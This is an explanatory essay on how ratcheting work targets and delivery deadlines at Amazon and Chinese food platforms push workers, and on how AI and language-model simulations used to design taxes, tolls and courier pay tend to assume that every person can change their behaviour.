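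Suppose five pickers have comfortable paces of 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 items an hour. Each month, the software sets the target at the previous month's median pace and warns anyone who falls below it. A jammed conveyor could reduce a picker's count by a few items, so each picker works at least five items an hour above the target.

| Month | Target | Pace of the slowest picker | Items per hour from all five |
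|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 80 | 500 |
| 2 | 100 | 105 | 545 |
| 3 | 105 | 110 | 560 |
| 4 | 110 | 115 | 580 |
| 5 | 115 | 120 | 600 |

By the fifth month, output is up 20% and the slowest picker is working 50% faster than her comfortable pace. If she hurts her back and leaves, the target still rises to 120, because that is also the median for the other four. The target stops rising only when most of the pickers can do no more than meet it.

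The margin of five items causes the increase. If the slower pickers had just met the target of 100, the median would have stayed at 100.

Higher targets are sometimes justified. People get faster with practice, and after a warehouse installs new equipment, nobody knows at first what a reasonable pace is. But a record of items per hour looks the same whether a picker has learned a better technique or stopped taking breaks.

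### Why economists expected people to hold back

The ratchet effect was a familiar problem in Soviet planning. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* recounts how a factory that met or exceeded its target got a higher one for later years. Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) models how an enterprise weighs the reward for doing well now against the harder target that follows. A manager whose factory could make 120 tractors might therefore make only 101 if the target was 100.

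Laffont and Tirole (1988) studied what happens when the side that sets the terms cannot commit to them in advance, and so can use what the other side's performance reveals to change them. A promise not to raise the target would remove the reason to hold back, but an employer that resets targets every week has made no such promise.

In an experiment reported in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (2011), Charness, Kuhn and Villeval found that people held back substantially when there was no competition in the labor market, and hardly at all when there was. Evidence from real firms is harder to interpret because the usual tests can indicate a ratchet effect where none exists, as Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer show in *The Ratchet Effect* (2020).

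In these models, people protect themselves by doing less. A picker whose employer ranks her against her colleagues cannot easily protect herself this way. If she is one of 1,000 and slows down alone, next month's median barely moves, but she drops toward the bottom of the ranking. The pickers could keep the target down only by slowing down together.

### How Amazon measures pace

The most detailed account of warehouse targets is *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report on Amazon by the majority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee, then chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders. The staff interviewed 135 people and collected more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos from workers, as well as 285 documents from Amazon.

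Workers described targets of up to 450 items an hour for picking and 600 an hour for sealing small packages. Meeting the sealing target means finishing one package every six seconds, or 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks. Screens at some workstations count the seconds since the last scan.

Amazon told the Senate HELP Committee that it compares each worker's weekly performance with others doing the same job at the same site. It may discipline the slowest 5%, and repeated discipline leads to dismissal, though the company says this is very rare. The rule applies to people who have worked there for at least 160 hours, and in 2020 it affected only those who also worked at half the expected rate or less. The committee could not establish whether the half-rate condition still applied. If it does, most workers are well above the rate that triggers an automatic warning, and the pressure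 to stay ahead of the target is much weaker than in the example.

Amazon also records idle time. One worker received a written warning for 48 idle minutes that he attributed to several trips to the restroom. His manager excused 14 minutes for the walk there and back but counted the other 34 against him, treating his time in the restroom as time when he could have been working.

These documents establish that Amazon ranks workers by pace and that its systems flag the slowest, but not that targets have risen because workers strained to meet them. The company gave the committee little information about how it sets targets, so the claim that it raises them in response to workers' effort is an inference from the system's design and from what workers said. One worker told committee staff that managers respond to a met target by pushing people "to beat your best number."

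### Amazon's own studies of pace and injury

In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, Amazon stopped disciplining people for working slowly and allowed unlimited unpaid time off. Injury rates in its warehouses fell to 40% below their 2019 level. A team called Project Soteria tried to find out why, using 28 weeks of data on about 423,000 employees and 42 possible causes, including customer demand and the weight people lifted.

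The team concluded that the pause in discipline had helped reduce injuries. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning about speed. Workers with an extra 15 hours of flexible time off were 15% less likely to report an injury. The team asked to keep the pause while it continued its research, but senior managers refused and asked for ideas that would not reduce productivity. Amazon narrowed the group facing discipline from the slowest 5% to the slowest 3% that October, but later returned to 5%.

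None of this evidence isolates the effect of discipline. The pandemic changed much more than the discipline policy, and managers partly made up for the pause by issuing more warnings about attendance and behavior. Someone with a sore back may slow down, get a warning and then report the injury, in which case the warning did not cause it.

Soteria's next analysis looked for the fastest pace that would keep injury risk below a set level. It estimated that pickers could go from 282 items an hour to 341 without more injuries, but only if Amazon also made several other changes, including full staffing and a more than sixfold increase in unpaid time off. The scheduling formula lacked this kind of calculation, which accounts for workers' injury risk when setting the pace. The committee found no sign that Amazon adopted Soteria's calculation.

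A small trial in 2021 came closer to isolating the effect of repetitive work. At one warehouse in Washington State, pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift on a different job. Early results showed half as many musculoskeletal disorders, which are injuries to muscles, joints and nerves, often caused by repeated movements. The picking rate dropped from 300 items an hour to 260, then rose above its starting level. If that result held at other sites, Amazon could reduce these injuries without a lasting loss of speed. Amazon says publicly that it uses some job rotation, but it gave the committee no evidence linking that rotation to the trial.

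Another team, Project Elderwand, calculated that pickers should handle at most 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift to protect their lower backs. The average was 2,398. The Senate HELP Committee cites the project's estimate that the limit would cut the risk of these disorders by 19.1%. The number of items would fall by the same percentage, so the project seems to have assumed that risk is proportional to repetitions. But it also found that each extra 100 items raises injury risk by 0.7% to 0.9%. At that rate, the limit would cut risk by only about 3% to 4%.

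Amazon tried using software to enforce the limit with compulsory breaks and says the tool did not work. Its own witness testified that the software could not hold people to the limit, so the test provides little evidence about whether the limit would have prevented injuries.

### Are slower workers simply more fragile?

In 2022, Amazon asked Core AI, a group of its economists and engineers, to check Soteria's work. The group found that faster workers had fewer injuries. Those averaging 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those averaging 100. The group suggested that some workers have both less skill and more "frailty", which it defined as an intrinsic likelihood of injury.

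This comparison is between different people, but the dispute is about what happens when an employer pushes one person to work faster. A strong 25-year-old may pick quickly and rarely get hurt, but that does not make a higher target safe for her or her 55-year-old colleague. Core AI had data on how fast people worked but not on the pace they were required to meet. It acknowledged that high targets might lead people to rush and injure themselves.

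Core AI also could not follow individuals over time, so it could not tell whether workers were slow before they were injured or became slow because of their injuries. A worker in Pennsylvania told the committee's staff that he used to pick 212 items an hour and managed only 55 after injuring his shoulder. In Core AI's data, someone like him would add to the evidence that slow workers are prone to injury.

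Even if frailty explains part of the pattern, it is a reason to set different targets for different people.

### Amazon's reply

Amazon rejects the Senate report's premise that speed causes injuries. It argues that injuries would then have risen as deliveries got faster, but its rate of recordable injuries in the United States, meaning those that need more than first aid, fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023. The rate of injuries that keep people off work fell by 75%. The company says deliveries got faster because it kept products closer to customers and removed steps along the way, not because it pushed people to work harder.

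Amazon calls Soteria an outdated, inaccurate analysis that it never used, and Elderwand a routine review of an idea that proved ineffective. It says the games on workers' screens, which the committee described as a way to drive up pace, are voluntary. It also says its first-aid centers do not delay outside treatment or hide injuries, and that interviews with 135 people cannot represent a workforce of more than 800,000. Its listed safety improvements include adjustable workstations and software that directs people to shelves between shoulder and mid-thigh height, which reduced the cumulative forces on the lower back by an average of 5%.

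Amazon says it bases its targets on what the team at each site achieves in a given week, adjusted for things like the season, and asks only for what "the vast majority of them are showing us is doable." That is a fair defense against the charge that head office invents impossible numbers. But it also describes the first step of the ratchet, because the pace people reach under pressure is taken as evidence of what they can do.

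The argument about delivery speed is a stronger objection to the report's title than to its evidence on pace. A parcel can arrive sooner because it shipped from a closer warehouse, even if no one picked it faster. Company-wide trends are therefore weak evidence of the risk to a picker whose own target goes up.

Amazon's best support comes from a court-like hearing in Washington State. The state's labor department had issued four citations covering three sites, alleging that repetitive motions and a fast pace put workers at risk of injury. After weeks of testimony, a judge dismissed all four in 2024. *Judge clears Amazon in high-profile warehouse safety probe* (2024), a summary by the trade association Washington Retail, says he found no substantial link between high injury rates and specific jobs. An appeals board upheld the decision that October, according to HR Grapevine's *Courtroom win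 for Amazon over safety, but Superior Court appeal coming* (2024). The department disagreed with the judge's reading of the facts and the law and planned to appeal to a higher court, the Bend Bulletin reported in *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial*. The evidence included Soteria's findings, and the ruling means that the state failed to prove its case at those sites. The ruling did not cover a later citation in the city of Sumner, which Amazon also appealed. In that citation, the department alleged that the pace made it "impractical for workers to follow Amazon's safety training", The Columbian reported.

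### Injury rates up to 2025

The Senate HELP Committee and Amazon both use figures that Amazon reports to the federal safety regulator, but they differ mainly in what they compare. The committee found that Amazon's warehouses had almost twice the injury rate of other companies' warehouses in every year from 2017 to 2023. Amazon prefers to compare its large warehouses with others that have more than 1,000 employees, because its own average 1,400.

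The starting year also affects whether injuries appear to have risen or fallen. Amazon's warehouse injury rate was 6.6% in 2020, 7.9% in 2021 and 6.9% in 2022, according to the Associated Press (2023). The rise in 2021 fits Soteria's account, because discipline for slow work had resumed in October 2020. The rate fell in 2022 without another pause in discipline, so other things affect injuries as well.

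An injured picker whom Amazon moves to lighter duties does not count as losing time from work. The Nation (2024) reported that the National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group, found 5.1 light-duty cases per 100 employees at Amazon, compared with 1.6 in the rest of the industry. Moving injured workers to lighter duties may therefore explain part of the large fall in lost-time injuries. Amazon called the reporting categories subjective and said that competitors file under different codes.

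*FAILURE TO DELIVER* (2025), an analysis by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, put Amazon's serious injury rate in 2024 at nearly twice that of its peers. It found that 38% of Amazon's American workers were at sites where the recordable injury rate had risen since 2023. The coalition's later article, *'Get back to work'*, reports that Amazon has 39% of the country's warehouse workers and 56% of their serious injuries.

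Amazon reports that the recordable injury rate in its American warehouses fell by 16% in 2025, leaving it 39% below its 2019 level. The lost-time injury rate did not change in 2025. Amazon attributes the decline to safer equipment, including robots that take over some lifting and sorting. If that is right, injuries can fall substantially without lower targets, but we still don't know how many more a slower pace would prevent.

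### Laws that require employers to disclose quotas

California passed the first state law on warehouse quotas, and New York, Washington, Oregon and Minnesota have followed. New York's law covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across several, according to Newsday. Workers can ask for their quotas and speed data in writing, and they may take meal and restroom breaks even if that makes them miss a quota. Employers may not fire workers for missing a quota they weren't told about or one that left no time for breaks, as Smith (2022) explains in *New York Enacts Law Targeting Amazon Work Rate Quotas*.

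These laws work best when a quota is a fixed number. In May 2024, California's labor commissioner proposed fines of $4.7 million and $1.2 million for two Amazon warehouses, alleging that the company had not disclosed its quotas. Amazon appealed, and its spokesperson told KQED that it has no fixed quotas and evaluates people over a long period relative to their site's whole team. A target has the same effect on a worker who expects a warning for missing it, whether or not it is fixed. If the target depends on how fast a picker's colleagues work, her employer cannot tell her next week's number in advance, but it could still disclose the formula and the point at which discipline starts.

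Fines under the law have been small for companies of this size. Before the Amazon case, California had fined Sysco $318,000 and Dollar General $1.3 million, according to the Sun Journal.

In 2024, New York added a second law, which aims to prevent warehouse injuries. Workers at JFK8, an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island with about 6,000 employees, say the company has sidestepped one law and ignored the other. In October 2026, a coalition of labor and community groups asked the state to investigate, according to the Teamsters' *COALITION DEMANDS NEW YORK DEPARTMENT OF LABOR INVESTIGATE AMAZON SAFETY VIOLATIONS* (2026). *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* reports that the state opened an investigation of JFK8 in early November. It was published by Open Society Foundations, which supports the union's campaign.

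For years, Wajdy Bzezi, one of the union's members, took painkillers to get through his shifts at JFK8. His scans from that time would have looked like those of a man who could manage the pace. In 2024 he woke up unable to open his hand. He could not work for almost a year and a half and lost two apartments. He is now back at the warehouse, lifting heavy plastic containers. "I got used to it," he said. "I need the money."

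### Delivery deadlines in China

Couriers in China faced a similar problem. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation of Meituan and Ele.me, the country's two largest food delivery platforms. A former manager of a Meituan delivery station recalled that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometer trip fell from an hour in 2016 to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Riders said they ran red lights and rode against traffic to avoid penalties for lateness.

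Sun Ping, a sociologist who studies the riders, told the magazine that their speeding also trained the system. Suppose a legal trip takes 40 minutes and the deadline is 38. A rider who runs two red lights arrives in 36, and the platform records a 36-minute trip. If the software predicts future trips from past ones, it will treat 36 minutes as normal unless the records also show that the rider ran the lights.

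Riders' and managers' accounts document the shorter deadlines and the dangerous riding well, but the claim that speeding led to shorter deadlines is a plausible inference. Meituan's engineers have described models that learn delivery times from past orders, but the platforms have not published data showing how much of the reduction came from speeding. Better routes and competition for impatient customers could also have shortened deadlines.

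Within days of the article, Ele.me offered customers a button to give a rider five or ten more minutes, and Meituan promised riders eight minutes of leeway. Many people criticized Ele.me for passing the decision to customers. In July 2021 seven government agencies told platforms to stop using the "strictest algorithm" to assess riders and to relax delivery times. Meituan then explained that it calculates four time estimates for each trip, one from its prediction model and three as safeguards, and gives the rider the longest. In 2025 Meituan said it would phase out pay deductions for late deliveries by the end of the year.

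The safeguards help only if they are not based on the same hurried trips as the prediction. Removing the deductions addresses the problem more directly, because a rider who can arrive late without losing pay has less reason to run a red light. The software then learns from a trip time that better reflects safe riding.

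## Do AI systems that design incentives build in people who can always adjust?

Toll, pay and delivery software learns from real people who have already paid a toll, accepted an offer or hurried a delivery. Researchers can instead simulate a population, let software test taxes, prices or wages on it, and keep whatever works best. Bad trials then hurt no one, and the researchers decide what each simulated person can do, so they could include a nurse who has to start work at seven. In the best-known systems, however, they mostly made everyone able to adjust their behavior.

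### Simulated workers and a simulated government

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) uses reinforcement learning to design income taxes. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gradually favors those that earn a higher score. Here, simulated workers learn how to do well under the current taxes, while a simulated government learns which taxes give the best results once the workers have adapted.

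The workers live on a grid with supplies of wood and stone. At each step a worker can move, gather materials, trade, build a house for money, or do nothing. For every worker, building a house takes 2.1 units of effort and moving one square takes 0.21. Workers differ mainly in skill, which sets how much they earn from each house. A worker's score rises with money and falls with effort. The government sets tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each simulated year and shares the revenue equally. It can see what the workers own and earn but not how skilled they are.

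Two programs that keep reacting to each other can fail to reach a stable result. To prevent this, the researchers exposed the workers to highly random taxes before the government began to optimize, so that the workers could respond well to almost any rate. The training therefore depends on workers being good at adjusting.

Compared with a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, the learned taxes raised the researchers' main measure of welfare by 8% with four workers and about 2% with ten. An earlier paper on the project, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported a 16% improvement in the trade-off between equality and productivity. Workers also learned to avoid tax by moving income from one year to another, which someone on a fixed salary cannot do.

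### Where the labor response comes from

The researchers also built a simpler economy to check their method against theory. It has 100 workers, each of whom chooses how many hours to work, up to 100. A worker's score is her income after tax minus 0.0005 × hours^3.5. With that exponent, if the share of each dollar that she keeps rises by 1%, she works 1 ÷ (3.5 − 1) = 0.4% more, whatever her wage, so every worker has an elasticity of 0.4. Without taxes, the lowest-paid worker would choose about 14 hours and the highest-paid about 96, so the 100-hour limit constrains no one.

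On the grid, the elasticity instead comes from what the workers learn to do. Zheng and colleagues estimated it at 0.87 by comparing total income under different flat taxes. But when they tried a range of values in Saez's formula, welfare was highest at about 3. They attribute much of the gap to trade between workers. If a higher tax leads the most skilled builder to buy less wood and stone, the workers who gather them earn less, even though their own tax rate has not changed.

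For a flat tax, the formula is

tax rate = (1 − *G*) ÷ (1 − *G* + elasticity)

*G* is the value the government places on a dollar left with taxpayers, relative to a dollar shared equally among everyone. If *G* is 0.5, the tax rate is 36% with an elasticity of 0.87 and 14% with an elasticity of 3.

Workers with fixed hours raise the best tax rate. With *G* still at 0.5 and everyone's elasticity at 0.4, the best rate is 56%. If half of all income goes to people who cannot change their hours, the average elasticity falls to 0.2 and the best rate rises to 71%. A government that wrongly assumes everyone can adjust would tax workers with fixed hours less than the formula recommends. The toll company that overestimated elasticity made the same kind of mistake, although this government returns the money in equal shares.

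### A barrier that workers cannot cross

One version of the AI Economist does include a binding limit. In "Split-World", water divides the map in two. The upper half has wood and stone, but the lower half has only stone, so workers there can get wood only by buying it. The software enforces the barrier by setting the probability of any forbidden move to zero.

The simulated government is not given the map, so the water is a constraint hidden from it. It still learned different taxes depending on which workers lived in the richer half, and it did better than the alternatives in nearly every comparison. It could do this because the water affected incomes in every simulated year it trained on.

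This is good evidence that an optimizer can account for a constraint it does not observe, if someone has built that constraint into the simulation. The same technique could be used to simulate a nurse who cannot change her hours. In Split-World, however, the water limits only where people can go, and everyone can still work more, work less or stop.

Zheng and colleagues warn that their simulations leave out many of the opportunities, costs and decisions that real people face, and that the results are not meant for any real economy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of tax policies depends on workers having only the responses included in the model. Real workers might also move abroad, for example. The ranking could also change if workers lack some of the options that the model gives them.

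### Language models as the public

More recent systems replace these workers with large language models, which can act out a written description of a person. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to play both 100 American workers and the tax planner. The researchers drew the workers' earning power from census data and gave each worker a persona.

Some of the personas mention constraints. A retail clerk lives paycheck to paycheck and has hours that "fluctuate with store needs", and a hospital nurse works long shifts with frequent overtime. But each can choose to work anywhere from 0 to 100 hours a week. The clerk's persona might lead the model to keep her hours steady, but no rule requires this. In one example prompt, the software tells a worker that she became worse off when she cut her hours and so needs to increase them, although a real clerk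 would have to ask her manager for more hours.

The personas mainly determine how satisfied each worker is with the tax system. An entrepreneur becomes dissatisfied above 50 hours a week because higher earnings push him into higher tax rates, while a teacher stays satisfied over a wide range of hours. The comparison leaves out whether either worker could get those hours.

Among workers simulated by Llama, the planner's taxes produced 93% more welfare than current US federal rates, and a schedule based on Saez's approach produced 114% more. Karten and colleagues list labor's instant response to taxes as a limitation.

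Simulated commuters have similar freedom. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025), 40 of them choose when to leave home on 40 successive days. They all start work at nine. For them, arriving an hour early is a third as bad as an hour of driving, so their schedule inflexibility is 20 minutes, compared with the 54 minutes Kreindler estimated in Bangalore. After a delay, they changed their departure times too much until the researchers added a rule that made them more reluctant to change.

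*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) comes closer to modeling a real constraint, because some of its travelers may find a bus or train too full to board. Their choices changed in ways that resembled people's choices in experiments. But these travelers know about the risk and can plan around it. The simulation also uses representative agents for whole groups, such as an income group, so a nurse with a fixed shift and a clerk with flexible hours would count as the same traveler if they earned the same.

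### Do simulated people respond like real ones?

Language models tend to overestimate how rational people are. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about which of two gambles people would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the gamble that paid more on average, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave the rational answer in tasks about beliefs.

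Assuming people are more rational than they are is a different error from leaving out a constraint they face. A perfectly rational nurse with only one way to get to work would still pay the toll. But the two errors can add up. If the simulation wrongly lets a perfectly rational nurse travel at ten, she will do so whenever the saving is worthwhile, while many real people who could travel at ten would stick to their routine.

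Tests of how simulated people respond to prices give mixed results. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) describes an experiment by Gui and Toubia in which 1,000 people said whether they would buy 40 household products at random prices. The real participants bought less as prices rose. The simulated shoppers bought more as prices rose from low levels, then less as prices rose further. An optimizer that relied on the simulated shoppers would predict that raising some low prices would attract customers.

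Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4, on choices between standard and premium products. People who see a purchase as a treat tend to care more about quality and less about price. Describing the purchase as a treat made every model choose the premium product more often. But among the ten models whose sensitivity to price and quality the researchers could measure, only 26% of model-description pairs showed both expected changes. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help. A model can therefore choose the same product as a person without responding to price in the same way, so its response to a new price is hard to trust.

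Not all of the errors exaggerate people's flexibility. *Valuing Time in Silicon* (2025) found that GPT-4o's value of travel time was broadly similar to people's but sometimes varied less with the circumstances of the trip. Those circumstances are decisive for a nurse who pays to be on time only when she is running late.

The persona's wording can greatly change the result. In *What Makes a Sale?* (2026), a simulation of shops and customers, the elasticity of demand was 2.58 among "price-sensitive" buyers and 0.76 among "price-indifferent" ones, in absolute value. The low elasticity here represents someone who doesn't care much about the price. A buyer who cares a lot but has no alternative could have the same elasticity, and a designer who described her as indifferent would again confuse "cannot" with "will not". *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* (2026) uses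 GPT-5-mini to play customers of the clothing chain H&M. Its example persona includes an age range, usual spending and a preference for trousers, but not whether the customer needs a pair urgently, such as for a new job.

### A test against real job applicants

The most relevant test for work schedules is *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026), which compared AI models with real applicants for a call center job. In the original experiment, Mas and Pallais had applicants choose between a standard nine-to-five office job and an alternative, such as working from home or having the employer set their hours a week ahead, and varied the pay for each job.

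As the pay gap between two jobs grew, real applicants shifted gradually from one to the other. Language models tended to choose the same job every time until the gap reached a certain size, then switch all at once. If they responded to tolls the same way, a planner using them to simulate drivers might see no effect at $6.90 and an empty road at $7.10. Those results would poorly predict traffic on a road where 200 drivers leave at various tolls and 800 never leave.

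Saxena and colleagues also tested decision models, a new kind of AI model that gives a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. The best of them reproduced the gradual shift much more closely. They were also closer to the spread of Americans' answers about how they would change their spending if their earnings rose or fell by 10%. Most of the language models matched that spread worse than random guessing would have.

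This is an advance in predicting average responses, but someone still has to write the list of options. As with the Boltzmann formula, the method can still assign probability to an option that a person does not have. The personas for the spending questions included age, income bracket and employment, but not savings, debts or dependents. The models' training data may also have included the human results, because both data sets were already public.

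In the human data, some applicants chose the less flexible job even when it paid $5 an hour less. Mas and Pallais took this as a sign that 25% to 30% of applicants were choosing at random, and the comparison with AI models removes the estimated effect of those random choices. That is reasonable for an optional benefit such as working from home, because a worker can accept the option and never use it. But on a toll road, the same correction would remove the effect of the nurse's choices, because she does not respond even to a large price difference.

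None of these tests compares simulated and real people under the same binding constraint, so we don't know whether a language model would keep a simulated nurse driving at half past six if her persona mentioned her shift, or how often it would do so if the persona didn't mention it. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on labor, recommends using such simulations mainly to generate and stress-test hypotheses, because simulated behavior may reflect the model's biases rather than how the population behaves. That advice seems right for incentives too.

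### Tolls that need no model of drivers

A toll system can avoid these errors by not modeling people at all. *Counting Cars* (2023), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes a method that raises or lowers tolls across a road network according to how many cars use each road. Express lanes already use similar rules. The method needs no data on where drivers are going or how much they value their time, which protects their privacy. In tests, it compared favorably with a hypothetical "oracle" that had all this data, and it did better than several traditional ways of setting tolls.

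The method does not model why a nurse pays the toll, so it cannot treat her payment as a sign of enthusiasm. But it can still overcharge her. If the remaining drivers still exceeded the road's capacity after every flexible driver had left, a simple rule of this kind would keep raising the toll, as software with a volume target would.

The comparison with the oracle measures how much worse the method performs because it doesn't know drivers' trips and preferences. It does not show what happens to a driver with only one usable road, since the method learns from drivers' choices between roads. In earlier work, the lead researchers proposed refunds that would give lower-income drivers more than they pay in tolls, and they plan to combine the two methods. These refunds would help a low-paid nurse, but because they are based on income, they would not account for her fixed hours.

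### Couriers who can always be persuaded

A pay system for couriers, by contrast, relies heavily on a model of workers' choices. In *Preference-aware compensation policies for crowdsourced on-demand services*, Nouli, Parmentier and Schiffer (2025) calculate the payment for each delivery or ride from the probability that a worker will accept it. Their policy balances the profit on a job against the chance that nobody takes it. Workers may reject every offer, and the model's only lower limit on pay is zero.

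In simulations with several types of worker, the policy earned 9% more than simpler pay rules. In tests based on real ride-hailing data, it earned 8% more when workers had weak location preferences and 20% more when they had strong ones. Nouli and colleagues attribute much of the gain on the real data to avoiding the "excessive compensation" the simpler rules paid. When they used a single choice model for all types of worker, performance dropped significantly.

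Their choice model is a logit, like the Boltzmann model, so the platform can bring the chance of acceptance as close to 100% as it likes by paying enough. The formula cannot represent a courier who has to collect her son at three and would refuse a job at that hour for any realistic fee.

In an invented example, a platform earns $20 from a three o'clock delivery. Half the available couriers have a school run and always refuse. Among the rest, 50% accept a $10 fee and 88% accept $12, as a logit would predict. The platform cannot tell the groups apart, so it sees only the overall acceptance rates of 25% and 44%. It fits a single logit to those two figures and uses it to calculate the most profitable fee.

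| | Fee | Acceptance the platform expects | Actual acceptance | Actual profit per offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform knows that half can never accept | $11.95 | 44% | 44% | $3.52 |
| Platform fits one logit to everyone | $13.76 | 63% | 49% | $3.05 |

The second platform pays an extra $1.81 to persuade parents who cannot come, but the money goes to flexible couriers, most of whom would have accepted the lower fee. In this case, assuming that everyone can adjust costs the platform money without helping the parents.

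Couriers who cannot afford to refuse would fare worse. If the platform fitted a separate choice model to them, it could offer them less, as in the example of the driver with a car payment. Nouli and colleagues measure success by the platform's reward, so their results do not show how much these couriers would lose.

### A design that expects some people not to respond

At least one design treats some people as unable to change how much they travel. In *Incentivizing Efficient Equilibria in Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy*, Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues (2021) consider roads shared by ordinary drivers and the customers of a driverless taxi service. The number of ordinary drivers is fixed, and they take whichever route is fastest. The system sets prices only for the taxi customers, who can accept a slower route for a lower fare or decide not to travel. It learns how they value time and money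 by asking them to choose between hypothetical routes.

Ordinary drivers pay no toll in this design, and in simulations they can benefit when taxi customers take other roads. A nurse who drives herself would therefore not be charged a toll she cannot avoid. If she took the driverless taxi, however, the system would treat her as flexible and still count not traveling as one of her options.

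## How can hidden constraints be found or allowed for?

A toll operator that wants to treat the nurse fairly can try to find out whether she has another way to get to work. It can also limit how high the toll goes or how suddenly it changes, which protects her even if nobody learns about her shift. Both approaches have drawbacks, and the first also creates a risk that the operator will use what it learns against her.

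### Learning from repeated offers

*When the Agent Learns Too* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) studies a payer who attaches a bonus to each of a person's options. The payer sees which option she picks but never sees what the options are worth to her, which she may still be learning herself. One of the paper's examples is a healthcare provider that pays patients to keep taking their medicine.

Every choice gives the payer some information. If she picks option A, then for every other option B,

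value of A + bonus for A ≥ value of B + bonus for B

Someone who is still learning will sometimes choose badly, so the software finds the set of values that violates these inequalities by the smallest total amount. It can estimate only the differences between values, because adding $5 to every option's value would not change any choice.

Suppose a commuter would need at least $7 to travel at 10:00 instead of 8:00, and her employer offers her random bonuses for the later trip. If she accepts $9 and refuses $5, the employer learns that her minimum is between $5 and $9. Once she has accepted $7.50 and refused $6.50, the employer knows it to within a dollar.

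Dogan and colleagues prove that random bonuses will expose a wrong estimate, and that the minimum chance of this rises with the square of the error. They also prove that the payer's average loss, compared with a payer who knew all the values from the start, shrinks toward zero over time. These results hold however the person learns, as long as her mistakes become rare quickly enough.

The proofs also assume that the bonuses can be large enough to change which option a person likes best, but no bonus does that for the nurse. Suppose the designer assumes that nobody prefers one hour to another by more than $15, and offers her up to $20 to travel at ten. She refuses every time. The software estimates her preference at $15, the maximum it allows, and keeps predicting that $16 would persuade her.

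Those failed predictions could be useful. A learner's mistakes should fade, so a person who keeps refusing offers that the model expects her to accept may not have the option. But a lecturer who would give up her early start for $50 would also keep refusing smaller offers, so responses to prices alone don't show whether someone is constrained. The medical example has the same problem. Dogan and colleagues list the cost of getting to a clinic among the reasons patients stop treatment. A larger payment could cover a taxi, but it wouldn't help a patient who lives where there are none.

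*Adaptive Incentive Design* (Ratliff and Fiez, 2018) considers a planner who sets incentives for many people at once. The planner knows the general formula for each person's costs but not the numbers in it, and estimates them from people's choices while adjusting the incentives. Under certain conditions, people's choices converge on the ones the planner wants. Learning the true numbers requires further conditions, mainly that the incentives keep varying enough. A planner can therefore get the behavior it wants while being wrong about why people behave that way.

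Their method assumes that people adjust until one more step would cost them as much as it earns them. Someone who has reached a hard limit stops before that point. Suppose leaving *x* minutes early costs a parent *k* × *x*² cents, where *k* is 1, and the planner pays 20 cents a minute. She would like to leave 10 minutes early, but her sitter can come only 5 minutes early, so she leaves then and the planner concludes that *k* is 2. She still leaves 5 minutes early when the payment rises to 40 cents and then 80, and the planner's estimate rises to 4 and then 8. An estimate of *k* that doubles whenever the payment doubles is another sign of a limit that the formula leaves out.

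### Groups and new options

Estimating responses separately for different groups is simpler. In the earlier example, only 200 of the 1,000 drivers are flexible. If 500 drivers work at a hospital, where 50 are flexible, and 500 work at a university, where 150 are flexible, the elasticities are −0.1 for the hospital and −0.3 for the university. The operator can then predict that a 10% higher toll will remove 5 hospital cars and 15 university cars.

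From this, the operator can see which employer's staff will bear most of the cost. Smaller groups show in more detail who will bear it. A group of one would show the most, but estimating one person's response requires making her many different offers, and a company would need to do the same to charge her individually.

Changing people's options provides information that changing prices cannot. On the road with 100 peak trips, where 60 drivers pay whatever the toll is, suppose the city adds a bus that reaches the hospital before seven, and 20 of the 60 stop driving. Those 20 had been driving because no bus ran in time. It is harder to tell why the other 40 still drive, since a driver who also drops off a child may need both the bus and a breakfast club before she can leave the car at home. If the city introduces the bus in randomly chosen neighborhoods first, it can separate the effect of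 the bus from other changes in traffic.

Such trials cost more than changing a number on a sign, but they can also solve the problem they detect. If each trip removed saves other people $6, removing those 20 drivers' trips saves $120 a morning, more than the $100 cost of a bus run. A later shift might cost the hospital less than that, or much more if patients need care at seven.

### When people have a reason to lie

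An operator could ask drivers when they have to be at work. Ratliff and Fiez note that people may not answer truthfully if they worry about privacy or do not trust whoever is asking. People may also overstate or understate their flexibility, depending on which benefits them. Shop workers overstate their availability to get more hours, while a toll exemption gives drivers a reason to understate how flexible their schedules are.

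Suppose 800 of 1,000 drivers cannot change their trips, and the operator exempts from the toll anyone who ticks a box saying so. Exempting the 800 reduces revenue but adds no cars to the road, because they would have driven anyway. The harm to traffic comes from false claims; if half of the 200 flexible drivers tick the box, the toll loses half its effect.

The usual answer is to check each driver's constraints. A hospital can confirm that a shift starts at seven, and a school can confirm when it opens. But checks take time, and some constraints have no paperwork. A woman who gets her father out of bed each morning may have nothing to show the operator, and someone with a chronic illness may not want to disclose it to a toll company. If the check makes the wrong decision for one driver in ten, 80 people with no alternative will still pay the toll and 20 flexible drivers will travel free.

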